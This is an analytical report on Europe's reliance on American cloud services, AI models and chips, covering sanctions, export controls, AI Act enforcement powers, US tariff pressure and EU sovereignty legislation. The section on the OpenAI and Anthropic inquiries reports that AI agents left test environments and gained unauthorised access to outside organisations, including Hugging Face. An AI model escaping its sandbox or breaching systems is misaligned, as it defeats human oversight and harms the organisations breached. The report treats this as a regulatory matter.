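The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 offers a partial defence. It forbids European companies to comply with the American laws listed in its annex, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. Members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to add the ICC sanctions, but a listing would not necessarily restore anyone's service. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that such a termination can be void, but that German courts must also consider whether keeping the customer would cause the company disproportionate losses. Telekom Deutschland's parent, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of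 its revenue in the United States. A European provider with large American sales can therefore have almost as strong a reason as an American one to comply with American sanctions.

EU sanctions have also led a US provider to cut off a customer. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU sanctioned the refiner. Microsoft restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

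### Export controls on a cloud service

Sanctions name a person or organisation, while export controls mostly cover a technology and can also bind foreign companies that pass it on, as they do with chips. Most ordinary cloud services need no export licence, so BIS would have to restrict them with a new rule or with a letter like the one to Anthropic.

Keeping data in Europe would not preserve access to a hosted model under an export ban. Software already installed in a European data centre would keep running, but it would gradually become less secure because each update is a new export.

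EU law provides no direct remedy if US export controls cut off a service. Europe's own export rules govern what leaves the Union, and the Commission cannot order a US company to export to Europe. The EU could retaliate under its 2023 Anti-Coercion Regulation if it found that the United States was using the controls to force a change in European policy, but retaliation would not restore the service.

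### What each remedy stops

| Remedy | Order to disclose data | Sanctions on a customer | Export ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored in the EU | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Keys held only by the customer | Strong protection for stored data | No protection | No protection |
| Separate European cloud owned by an American company | Uncertain | Weak | Keeps running for a time |
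| European-owned operator with American software | Fairly strong | Moderate | Keeps running, but updates may stop |
| Fully European provider | Strong, unless it does business in the United States | Moderate to strong | Strong for software, weaker for new chips |

Data residency is the weakest of these, but it makes GDPR compliance easier and reduces the number of countries whose police could seize a server. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, finished in 2025, is meant to keep customers' data in the EU and its close neighbours such as Norway.

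Encryption protects data only if the provider never has the key. All three American companies encrypt stored data, but Amazon manages the keys by default. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft could tell the National Assembly how many customers hold their own keys. Some customers hesitate to do so because they would lose their data if they lost the only key.

AI makes it harder to keep data encrypted, because a model has to process them in readable form. A file that is safe in storage becomes readable when an employee asks for a summary. *Confidential computing* reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the processor, where the cloud company's staff cannot see them. The customer then has to trust the chip maker, which is usually also American. Homomorphic encryption would let a computer work on data without decrypting them, but Amazon told the inquiry that it has no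 widely available version.

Amazon opened a separate European cloud in January 2026. Its first data centres are in Germany, and its EU-based staff have a copy of the source code so that they can keep the service running if Europe is cut off from the rest of the world. Amazon still owns it, so an American judge could order the parent company to obtain data from its subsidiary, and it is uncertain whether the European managers could refuse. Amazon relies instead on its Nitro hardware, which it says prevents its own operators from reading customers' data.

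France has gone further with SecNumCloud, a security label that requires protection from non-European laws. The defence company Thales runs S3NS, which uses Google's software and earned the label in December 2025. Google owns 5% of S3NS and has an observer's seat without a vote. Google leaves each update on a quarantined server. Thales's engineers, who have access to the source code, inspect it and decide whether to install it. Orange and Capgemini own a similar company, Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software and was still waiting for the label in May.

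Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if updates stop, but how safe it would be by then is disputed. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, thinks missing updates would take six months or more to become a serious risk, because attackers usually have to combine many small weaknesses. But Chatelain cited an estimate from France's cybersecurity agency that attackers exploit a new flaw within five days on average. Limantour's estimate may hold for ordinary flaws, but a single severe one could force Thales to write its own fix within days for software it did not design.

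A fully European provider avoids that problem if its software is European or open source, but it may still have to answer to courts in other countries where it has subsidiaries. In September 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order for OVHcloud to hand over data stored in Europe to Canadian police. The company challenged the order. A European provider that sells AI services also still needs Nvidia's chips.

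Customers can also install software on their own machines with no outside connection. Google and Microsoft both offer this, including for AI models. It protects against disclosure orders and sudden cut-offs, since, as Geraud de Lescazes pointed out, nobody can cut off a system that has no outside connection. But customers lose much of the cloud's appeal, such as being able to rent a thousand more processors for an afternoon.

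### The providers' reply

American providers consider a general shutdown very unlikely. De Bilbao told the National Assembly that it would be suicidal for Microsoft, given its investment in Europe. The market figures support her view. The big three hold 70% of a €61 billion market, or about €43 billion a year, so a shutdown would mean Washington giving up a large American export.

This argument is much weaker for a single customer. Microsoft earns almost nothing from one prosecutor's email account, and a company facing criminal penalties has little reason to take risks for it. Microsoft's lawyers have reportedly found a way to avoid the conflict by arguing that the company only provides a platform and that customers decide who uses it. That reasoning might protect a sanctioned employee of a large organisation if the US Treasury accepts it, but it would not help Guillou open a private account.

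Smith promised in April 2025 that Microsoft would "promptly and vigorously contest" any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. If Microsoft lost in court, it would arrange for the service to continue (Chan (2025), in *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). These arrangements include keeping copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. Google has also promised customers access to its code if it has to interrupt its service, but admits that customers would need capable engineers to run it.

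The providers also argue that leaving would expose customers to dangers more likely than action by the US government. Amazon says it blocked more than 300 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2025, and it helped Ukraine's government move its data abroad within hours of the Russian invasion in 2022. For a small company with no security staff, criminals are probably a greater threat than the US government. A ministry or a court can less easily accept the risk from the US government in exchange for better security, because it may have to negotiate with that government or investigate it.

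Amazon promises customers of its European cloud 12 months' notice before it ends a service. That promise binds Amazon when it makes a commercial decision, but a US government order can take effect much sooner, as the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic did in June when it took effect the same day.

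## Does this dependence weaken Europe's enforcement of its own laws?

Europe's need for American AI probably weakens its enforcement a little, but American tariffs seem to have had more influence. The European Commission has kept fining American technology companies, though it reportedly held back one decision over trade concerns. In October 2026 it sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic under the EU's AI Act, and it may soon open full investigations.

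### The argument, step by step

The claim that dependence weakens enforcement has four premises:

1. Europe needs American models and chips.
2. The US government or American companies can withhold them, or retaliate in some other way.
3. European regulators expect this.
4. They therefore enforce EU law less strictly than they otherwise would.

The first claim is mostly true. Three American companies receive about 70% of Europe's cloud spending, and Nvidia has no European rival. But if Europe lost access to an AI model, it could replace it more easily than it could replace Nvidia's chips.

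The order to Anthropic in June 2026 showed that Washington can withhold a model, and companies can do so too. In July 2024 Meta said the EU would not get its next Llama models that handle images as well as text, because the company found European regulation unpredictable. On 25 August 2025, four days after the EU had promised to buy $40 billion of American AI chips, President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. He has not carried out the threat about chips against the EU, and doing so would reduce Nvidia's sales.

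When a regulator gives way to a tariff threat, the cause is Europe's dependence on American customers rather than on American AI. A tariff on German cars would hurt just as much if Europe made all its own models and chips.

The third and fourth premises are harder to check, because they concern what officials think and what they would have done without the threats.

### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

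The AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

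The AI Office, a part of the Commission, has sole authority over the rules for these models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes. The act gives it and the Commission four main powers:

- Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model when the documents are not enough, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing.
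- Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage gives the higher limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million:

15,000,000 ÷ 0.03 = 500,000,000

The Commission can fine a company just for refusing to hand over information, wherever the company has its headquarters, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Before any fine, the company receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply. It can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or raise it.

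In urgent cases, the European Commission can use the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. It needs only a risk of serious damage and an initial finding that the developer has probably broken the law.

Dependence probably discourages the Commission from withdrawing a model more than from fining its developer, because a fine leaves European customers with the service. If the Commission ordered a widely used hosted model off the market, those customers would lose it, as they lost Fable 5 in June. Withdrawing an open-weight model would achieve little, because nobody can recall the copies.

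### How to inspect a model on another continent

If the AI Office has only documents, it has to trust what the developer wrote. To check those claims, it needs access to the model itself, and every copy of a closed model may be on servers in the United States. With an ordinary customer account, the Office can see how the model answers with its safeguards on, but not how it behaves without them or whether the developer's test environments are secure.

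The July regulation therefore allows the Commission to ask for much more, including the weights, the source code, access to the hosting infrastructure, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed so that testing is practical. It can also make the developer switch off its logs so that the developer cannot see which tests the Commission runs.

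Suppose the AI Office wants to know what a model hosted in Virginia can do once someone gets around its safeguards.

1. It tells the developer the legal basis and purpose of the request, and sets a deadline.
2. The developer opens a remote connection to a version without safeguards.
3. Experts in Brussels run their tests with the developer's logging switched off.
4. They also put some questions to the model through an ordinary account. Large differences that the safeguards do not explain could mean that the developer has supplied a different model.

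The developer has to cooperate at the second step, because EU officials cannot enter a data centre in Virginia and access the model themselves. If they asked for a copy of the weights instead, they would need enough chips to run the model and very good security to prevent its theft. A company that wants to keep selling in Europe has a strong reason to cooperate, but the US government might not let it.

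Under the June order, most of the AI Office's staff and experts would have counted as foreign nationals, so Anthropic would have needed an American licence to let them test Fable 5. If the Commission had already had its powers, it could have demanded access that American law forbade. The conflict never arose because the order ended a month before the powers began. In a similar case, the company could argue that a fine was disproportionate, and the Commission would still not have seen the model. Dependence can therefore block enforcement even if EU officials do not fear retaliation.

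The AI Office also has limits unrelated to Washington. Agence Europe reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and holds its formal powers in reserve. A small office that gets most of its information from the companies it supervises would probably start with talks even if those companies were all European, though critics could see the approach as deference to American companies.

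### The OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

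The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the requests on 9 October with the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. She said the first had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, but did not name any company. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel was holding a special meeting on incidents of loss of control, according to the European Commission.

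It is disputed whether the AI Act covers the two incidents. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, so that developers can experiment without asking a regulator first. It also excludes models that exist only for scientific research. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during testing.

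The Commission could make two arguments in reply. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the outside organisations' systems were real. This is fairly weak, because the act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these breaches. The second is better. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use, and that duty would mean little if everything that happened in a laboratory were exempt. But the duty applies most clearly to a model already on sale, so the strength of this argument depends largely on which models the companies were testing.

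By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

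The AI Office used its first formal power within about ten weeks of receiving it. It would hardly have done so if fear of another cut-off like the one in June had paralysed it, but sending questions is much less risky than imposing a fine or restricting a model. If the Commission now drops the matter, Article 2 will give it a respectable legal reason, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

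### Threats from Washington

Most American pressure so far has concerned digital laws older than the AI Act. The main targets are the Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and the Digital Markets Act, which stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services.

The pressure is now personal as well as commercial. On 23 December 2025 the US State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, who had overseen the Digital Services Act as a European commissioner. The others ran groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had already left office, but the bans give serving officials a reason to worry about their travel and later careers.

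Most of the other threats involve tariffs. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on EU countries that planned new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Such threats can work on an ally. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

*US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July 2026 that 25 members of Congress had asked the president to consider trade investigations. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026).

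The next day Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs on countries whose trade practices the United States finds unreasonable or discriminatory. He warned that the EU would "pay a very big price" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). No formal notice appears to have followed by early December.

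In November, the trade office proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). The proposal came from a different Section 301 case, which concerns excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies, not technology fines (USTR, 2026). The two could still become linked in negotiations, because American officials can offer to lower a tariff in exchange for concessions on another issue.

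They have reportedly made such an offer already. Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quotes a Politico report from October that the United States would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had passed this message on to the member states. The report is good evidence for the third premise, that regulators expect retaliation, but the retaliation in this case concerned steel.

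Washington can also cite the AI Opportunity Statement against strict AI rules, but that text threatens nobody.

### Fines despite the threats

If the threats had stopped enforcement, the Commission would not have imposed these fines:

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | Digital Markets Act | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | Digital Markets Act | €200 million |
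| September 2025 | Google | Competition law | €2.95 billion |
| December 2025 | X | Digital Services Act | €120 million |
| July 2026 | Google | Digital Markets Act | €890 million |

The fine on Google is the most relevant to AI, because Google supplies Europe with cloud computing and frontier models. The Commission imposed it only three weeks after Washington lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models, so officials went ahead having just seen access to AI cut off. There is no public sign that Google or the US government withheld any AI service from Europe in response.

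A list of fines doesn't show which cases the Commission delayed, softened or never opened. At least one fine was delayed. According to press reports, the Commission planned to announce Google's fine on 1 September 2025, but the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected because Washington had not yet cut its tariffs on European cars, and the announcement came on 5 September. This is direct evidence that trade worries can affect enforcement, but the delay lasted only a few days and the worry was about car tariffs rather than chips.

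The amounts may also have been lower than they would have been without American pressure. The July 2026 fine was about $1 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of $403 billion the year before:

1 ÷ 403 ≈ 0.25%

The Commission's 2018 fine over Google's Android system was about 4.6% of Alphabet's turnover, and its September 2025 fine was about 1%. The legal maximum was 10%. The drop is consistent with the Commission having become more cautious, but the cases involve different laws, and the practices lasted for different lengths of time. Alphabet's turnover has also more than tripled since the Android decision, so a fine of the same size would now be a much smaller share of it.

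### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, two months after Virkkunen said she opposed one. American pressure may have contributed, since press reports at the time said that the Commission was discussing changes to the act with the Trump administration.

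The official explanation for the amendments is more mundane. According to the final text from the Council of the EU, they address "certain implementation challenges", which the European Commission says consultations revealed during 2025. One well-documented challenge is that the European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The act describes in general terms how accurate and secure a high-risk system must be, and technical standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet those requirements. MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* reports that even when Virkkunen opposed a delay in September 2025, she stressed that the standards had to be ready.

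In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause. Their main argument was competitiveness, and Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made a similar case for pausing the high-risk rules. American technology companies wanted lighter rules too, but the Commission had plenty of domestic reasons to propose the delay.

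The choice of which duties to postpone is better evidence of the EU's motives than the official reasons, and it suggests that Brussels was not mainly trying to please Washington. The delayed rules bind European banks, employers and machine makers as well as American software companies. The rules for general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers, and the EU did not postpone its power to enforce them. Lawfare makes the same distinction. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more authority over AI systems built into the largest online platforms and over systems made by the same company as their underlying model. If Brussels had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would more likely have delayed the model rules and left the others alone.

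That does not rule out American influence. The administration may have asked for more and received only the part that European industry also wanted. But the delay would probably have happened even without American pressure, since late standards and European lobbying are enough to explain it.

### What would show that dependence was the cause

To show that dependence on American AI weakens enforcement, a researcher would have to separate its effect from those of tariffs, legal doubts and staff shortages. Comparing similar cases would help. If the Commission treated an American developer more leniently than Mistral or DeepSeek for the same failure, staff shortages and legal doubts could not easily explain the difference, though tariffs still could.

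Comparing how the Commission treats two American companies, a platform and an AI developer, could then help to rule out tariffs as the reason for weak enforcement. Washington objects to fines on app stores and social networks as well as on AI developers, but Europeans can manage without a new app store feature more easily than without the best AI models. If the Commission kept fining platforms heavily while it let AI developers off for equally serious breaches, dependence on AI would be a likely reason. The comparison is not possible yet because the Commission has not finished a case against a model developer.

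It would be weaker but still useful evidence if decisions repeatedly slipped while the EU was negotiating over chip licences or access to a new model, but went ahead on schedule at other times. The Google delay of September 2025 followed that pattern, but the negotiations were over car tariffs. No comparable case involving chips or models has become public.

The most convincing proof that dependence weakens enforcement would be internal documents, such as a memo advising the Commission not to restrict a model because European hospitals or banks could not replace it. Such a memo may never exist, or may stay secret for years. The procedural rules don't help much. The Commission needs a formal decision to close proceedings against a developer, but the rules do not require it to explain why it never opened them.

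## What is Europe doing to reduce its dependence, and could it succeed?

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed one law to expand Europe's chip industry and another to steer public bodies towards European cloud services. The European Parliament and the member states are still debating both. The EU also plans seven very large AI data centres for about €30 billion, which Amazon invests in roughly eight weeks. Within a few years, Europe could probably keep its essential services running if Washington cut off an American cloud or model, but it is very unlikely to replace American AI chips by 2030.

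### The Technological Sovereignty Package

The Commission presented the package on 3 June, nine days before the US order to Anthropic. It consists of Chips Act 2.0, the Cloud and AI Development Act, a strategy for open-source software and a plan for AI in the energy sector, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

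The Commission wants €200 billion to go into data centres by 2036. It also wants €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for gigafactories and other cloud and AI projects, and €2 billion for open-source software. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for mobilising money, much of it from private investors. The cloud law would cost the EU budget only about €35 million from 2028 to 2034, mainly for 25 officials and contract staff.

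The first Chips Act, from 2023, aimed to raise the EU's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but in 2025 the European Court of Auditors forecast a share of 11.7%. Intel cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg that same year because it did not expect enough demand. Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026) reports that the proposed new Chips Act would support advanced chip design and manufacturing and limit permit procedures to 12 months. It would also expand cooperation with partner countries and create a "quality label" for chip regions, according to w.media's *EU proposes tech sovereignty package* (2026).

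The act may help more by trying to bring chipmakers and potential customers together than by speeding up permits, since a factory without orders closes however quickly it was built. Faster permits would not have saved the Magdeburg project, for example. Even the full €120 billion would pay for only limited production of the most advanced chips, given that TSMC alone planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026.

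### What public buyers would have to do

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The table draws on the proposal and on Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026).

| Level | Who would have to use it | Main requirements | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
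| 1 | All public bodies | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no duty to report unexploited security flaws to a foreign government | Yes |
| 2 | Bodies whose work affects public order | Staff in the EU, a security certificate, audits of foreign source code, and protection from foreign data orders and sanctions | Uncertain |
| 3 | The same, for more sensitive work | Ownership and control in the EU | Only if the Commission approves the provider's home country |
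| 4 | The most critical work, such as defence | No foreign control over the software either | No |

The condition about security flaws seems to be aimed at China, which since 2021 has required companies to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours. The condition would probably keep out Alibaba and Huawei but not Amazon.

American companies have the most at stake at Level 2. Amazon's European cloud meets the conditions on staff and servers, but its parent company is still subject to American orders. American providers could keep most of the public market if auditors accept technical barriers as sufficient protection, but no American company can pass if auditors insist that American law must not reach the provider at all.

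For level 3, the Commission can approve a foreign country that meets six conditions. Two of these are that the country cannot force a provider to disrupt a service or to apply sanctions that European law does not recognise, and that it does not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court and the order to Anthropic make it hard to see how the United States could meet either. S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's software, might reach level 3 because Thales controls it, but it would struggle to reach level 4 because Google develops the software.

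Electron Libre's *72 mentions of sovereignty, zero definitions* objects that the act never defines sovereignty, so in practice the four levels serve as the definition. "High-risk supplier" is a different category, found in the revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that the Commission proposed in January 2026. That revision would let the EU bar companies from critical networks if they come from countries it considers a cybersecurity concern, and its most likely targets are Huawei and ZTE. An American provider could therefore be considered too foreign to serve a defence ministry without being classed as a high-risk supplier.

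Suppose a German health authority keeps patient records on Amazon's ordinary cloud.

1. Germany has a year after the law takes effect to decide which public activities affect public order and which level each one needs. It assigns patient records to level 3.
2. It reports the result within three months, and the Commission can impose a different level.
3. The authority has to move the records to a level 3 service within 12 months at most.
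4. When it looks for a new provider, it can still choose an unrecognised one if no recognised service is suitable, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate.

The first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. If the cloud act takes as long, it will apply from January 2028, and the records could remain with Amazon until January 2030. The exception for cost could delay the move further, since the act does not define "disproportionate". The Commission's internal reviewers, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, had already asked in *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) for a clearer account of the cost of moving data and software.

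The levels apply to cloud services. They probably cover hosted AI models too, because customers use them over a network, but the act has no separate test for who made a model. Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI products would instead have to give some credit for "Union added value", such as European research, software or hardware. The suggested maximum is 15 points out of 120:

15 ÷ 120 = 12.5%

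A French bidder with all 15 points would still lose to an American bidder with none that scored 16 points more on price and quality. Large American companies can also earn some of these points by doing research in Europe.

### The dispute in Parliament and Council

Neither the Council nor Parliament appears to have settled its final position on Chips Act 2.0 or the cloud act by early December. Ministers debated Chips Act 2.0 on 24 September (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council*, 2026) and a separate overhaul of general procurement rules on 3 December (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that members of Parliament want the cloud act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its companies compete worldwide. Cattan welcomes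 a Parliament report that challenges the Commission's emphasis on building data centres quickly (*The European Parliament Takes a Step From 'AI First' Toward 'People First'*, 2026).

Critics disagree about whether the Cloud and AI Development Act is too strict or too weak. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) finds that several European groups support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Irion's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) argues that it is more likely to preserve the status quo, partly because the stricter levels apply only to activities that affect public order.

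Trade law probably explains that narrow wording. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised to let American companies compete for many public contracts, but the agreement allows exceptions for public order. A general preference for European clouds would be easier to challenge. The resulting protected market may be small. Grosswald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* cites a Financial Times figure that the strictest level would cover about 1% of public procurement. European providers will be affected much more by how many activities governments assign to level 3.

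Enforcement could also be uneven. The authorities of the country where a provider has its main EU office would assess its application, which probably means Ireland for Microsoft and Google and Luxembourg for Amazon. Apple and Microsoft together pay 40% of Ireland's corporate tax (Stan, 2026, *Ireland takes EU presidency with Big Tech conflict*). Other countries could object to a lenient decision and ask the Commission to overrule it, which would limit Ireland's ability to favour its largest taxpayers.

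### Seven gigafactories for €30 billion

The Commission defines a gigafactory as a data centre big enough to train the most advanced AI models. It first planned up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. In 2025 it received 76 expressions of interest, proposing 60 sites in 16 member states. It had meant to open the formal competition for sites around the end of that year. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still described the gigafactories as a plan, now for seven sites at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua.

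The EU intends to pay up to 17% of the capital cost, and the host countries at least the same amount. Private investors would have to provide most of the rest, and they will want paying customers.

Amazon plans to invest about $220 billion in 2026 alone, according to Fortune, though some of that goes on warehouses. At $1.15 to the euro, the gigafactories would cost $34.5 billion over several years:

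34.5 ÷ 220 ≈ 0.16, or about eight weeks of Amazon's spending

The number of chips this would buy depends on three assumptions: that none of the money is reserved for running costs, that 60% of it pays for computing equipment and the rest for buildings, power and cooling, and that a current Nvidia chip costs $50,000 including its share of the server and network.

34,500,000,000 × 0.6 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 414,000 chips

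That is about 59,000 per site, just over half the number the Commission first described. If the chips performed like Nvidia's B200, the seven sites together would match roughly 940,000 H100s, slightly less than Meta's AI laboratory had at the end of 2025. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year until the end of 2027, the gigafactories would have about 0.5% of the total, though newer chips would raise that share somewhat.

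This would greatly help European researchers and start-ups, who now struggle to rent even a few thousand chips at once, though it would not be enough to compete with the largest American developers. Spreading the chips over seven countries makes the plan easier to agree on, but training one very large model works best with all the chips in one place.

Most of the chips will almost certainly come from Nvidia. Europe's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, already runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and the EU has told Washington it intends to buy $40 billion of American AI chips. Under the cloud act, using European-designed chips would be one of five criteria for becoming a "strategic project", but a data centre would need to meet only two, so it could qualify without them.

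### Can European suppliers fill the gap?

Mistral is Europe's best hope for AI models. In late October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, The Next Web reported. The best open-weight models are still Chinese, and the strongest trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in Epoch AI's cyber tests, so Large 4 is probably further behind. A customer may not notice the difference when summarising documents or answering routine questions, but it would matter much more to a bank that wanted to find flaws in its own software before attackers did.

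Large 4 is still small enough for many organisations to run themselves. Stored at 8 bits per parameter, it takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Eight H200s, the usual number in one server, have 1,128 gigabytes of memory. At $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the hardware would cost about $280,000. A hospital group could afford that, though one server would not handle thousands of users at once.

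Mistral itself depends on American hardware. In 2025 it announced a cloud service that would use 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Its largest shareholder is ASML, which invested €1.3 billion that year.

European cloud companies can already provide storage, email and ordinary computing, and some are expanding. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building an €11 billion data centre in Brandenburg. European providers mostly lack the range of services that Amazon and Microsoft offer on top of basic computing, and the customers to pay for developing them. Public money could help with the shortage of customers. The EU's open-source strategy puts European spending on American proprietary IT at €264 billion a year, according to Inside Global Tech. Moving 1% of that to European companies would give them €2.6 billion a year, more than twice OVHcloud's annual revenue.

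Europe is weakest in AI chips. SiPearl of France designs general-purpose processors for supercomputers. Axelera of the Netherlands and VSORA of France design chips for running finished models, a much easier market to enter than training. No European company sells a real alternative to Nvidia's chips for training frontier models. The EU's most advanced chip factory, near Dublin, belongs to Intel.

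### Governments that are already switching

Some governments are replacing American software without waiting for the cloud act. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has moved its administration's email off Microsoft's software and replaced Microsoft Office on most of its computers. It expected to save €15 million in licence fees in 2026, against one-off costs of €9 million. France plans to replace Teams and Zoom in its civil service by 2027 with Visio, a video service that the state developed.

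These projects can fail even when the software works. Munich spent about a decade moving its computers to Linux, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows after complaints from staff and a change of mayor. Schleswig-Holstein's switch is easier than replacing a cloud platform on which hundreds of specialised programs depend. heise online's *Digital liberation* reports that the European Parliament called in January 2026 for publicly funded software to be free for everyone to reuse. That would let one administration build on software another had paid for.

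The United Kingdom, by contrast, is letting American companies build most of its AI infrastructure while it tries to develop a few specialities of its own. In September 2025, American companies promised to invest £31 billion there, including £22 billion from Microsoft. The government has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British companies, and it has offered to buy up to £100 million of AI hardware from British start-ups.

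British cloud providers could serve EU governments at level 3 only if the Commission approved the United Kingdom as an associated country. The EU already accepts British data-protection law. But British ministers can secretly order companies to help investigators obtain data, and in 2025 they used that power against Apple's encrypted storage. This power could conflict with another of the six conditions, which bars a country from using its control over a provider to obtain data unlawfully.

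### Three strategies

| Strategy | Cost | Time | Protects mainly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a full European stack | Hundreds of billions of euros | A few years for cloud services, well over ten for chips | Every kind of cut-off, if it succeeds |
| Stay in the American stack and strengthen Europe's indispensable parts | Billions | Works now where Europe has a monopoly; five to ten years for new ones | Long, general cut-offs |
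| Keep several suppliers and use open-weight models | Thousands to millions per organisation | Months to two years | Sudden loss of a hosted model or service |

These costs and times are rough estimates. For the full stack, the Commission's targets add up to €422 billion if none of the money is counted twice. A 2025 report for the Bertelsmann Foundation, a German think tank, estimated €300 billion over ten years. The Commission's figure, spread over a decade, is about $49 billion a year, less than a quarter of what Amazon is investing in 2026.

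Supporters of the *full stack* have a good answer to the comparison with Amazon, which is that Europe doesn't have to match American companies in size, only to have something adequate that nobody else can switch off. They can also point to Airbus, which lost money for years and now delivers more airliners than Boeing. But it took Airbus more than 30 years to overtake Boeing, and it still buys engines and parts from American companies.

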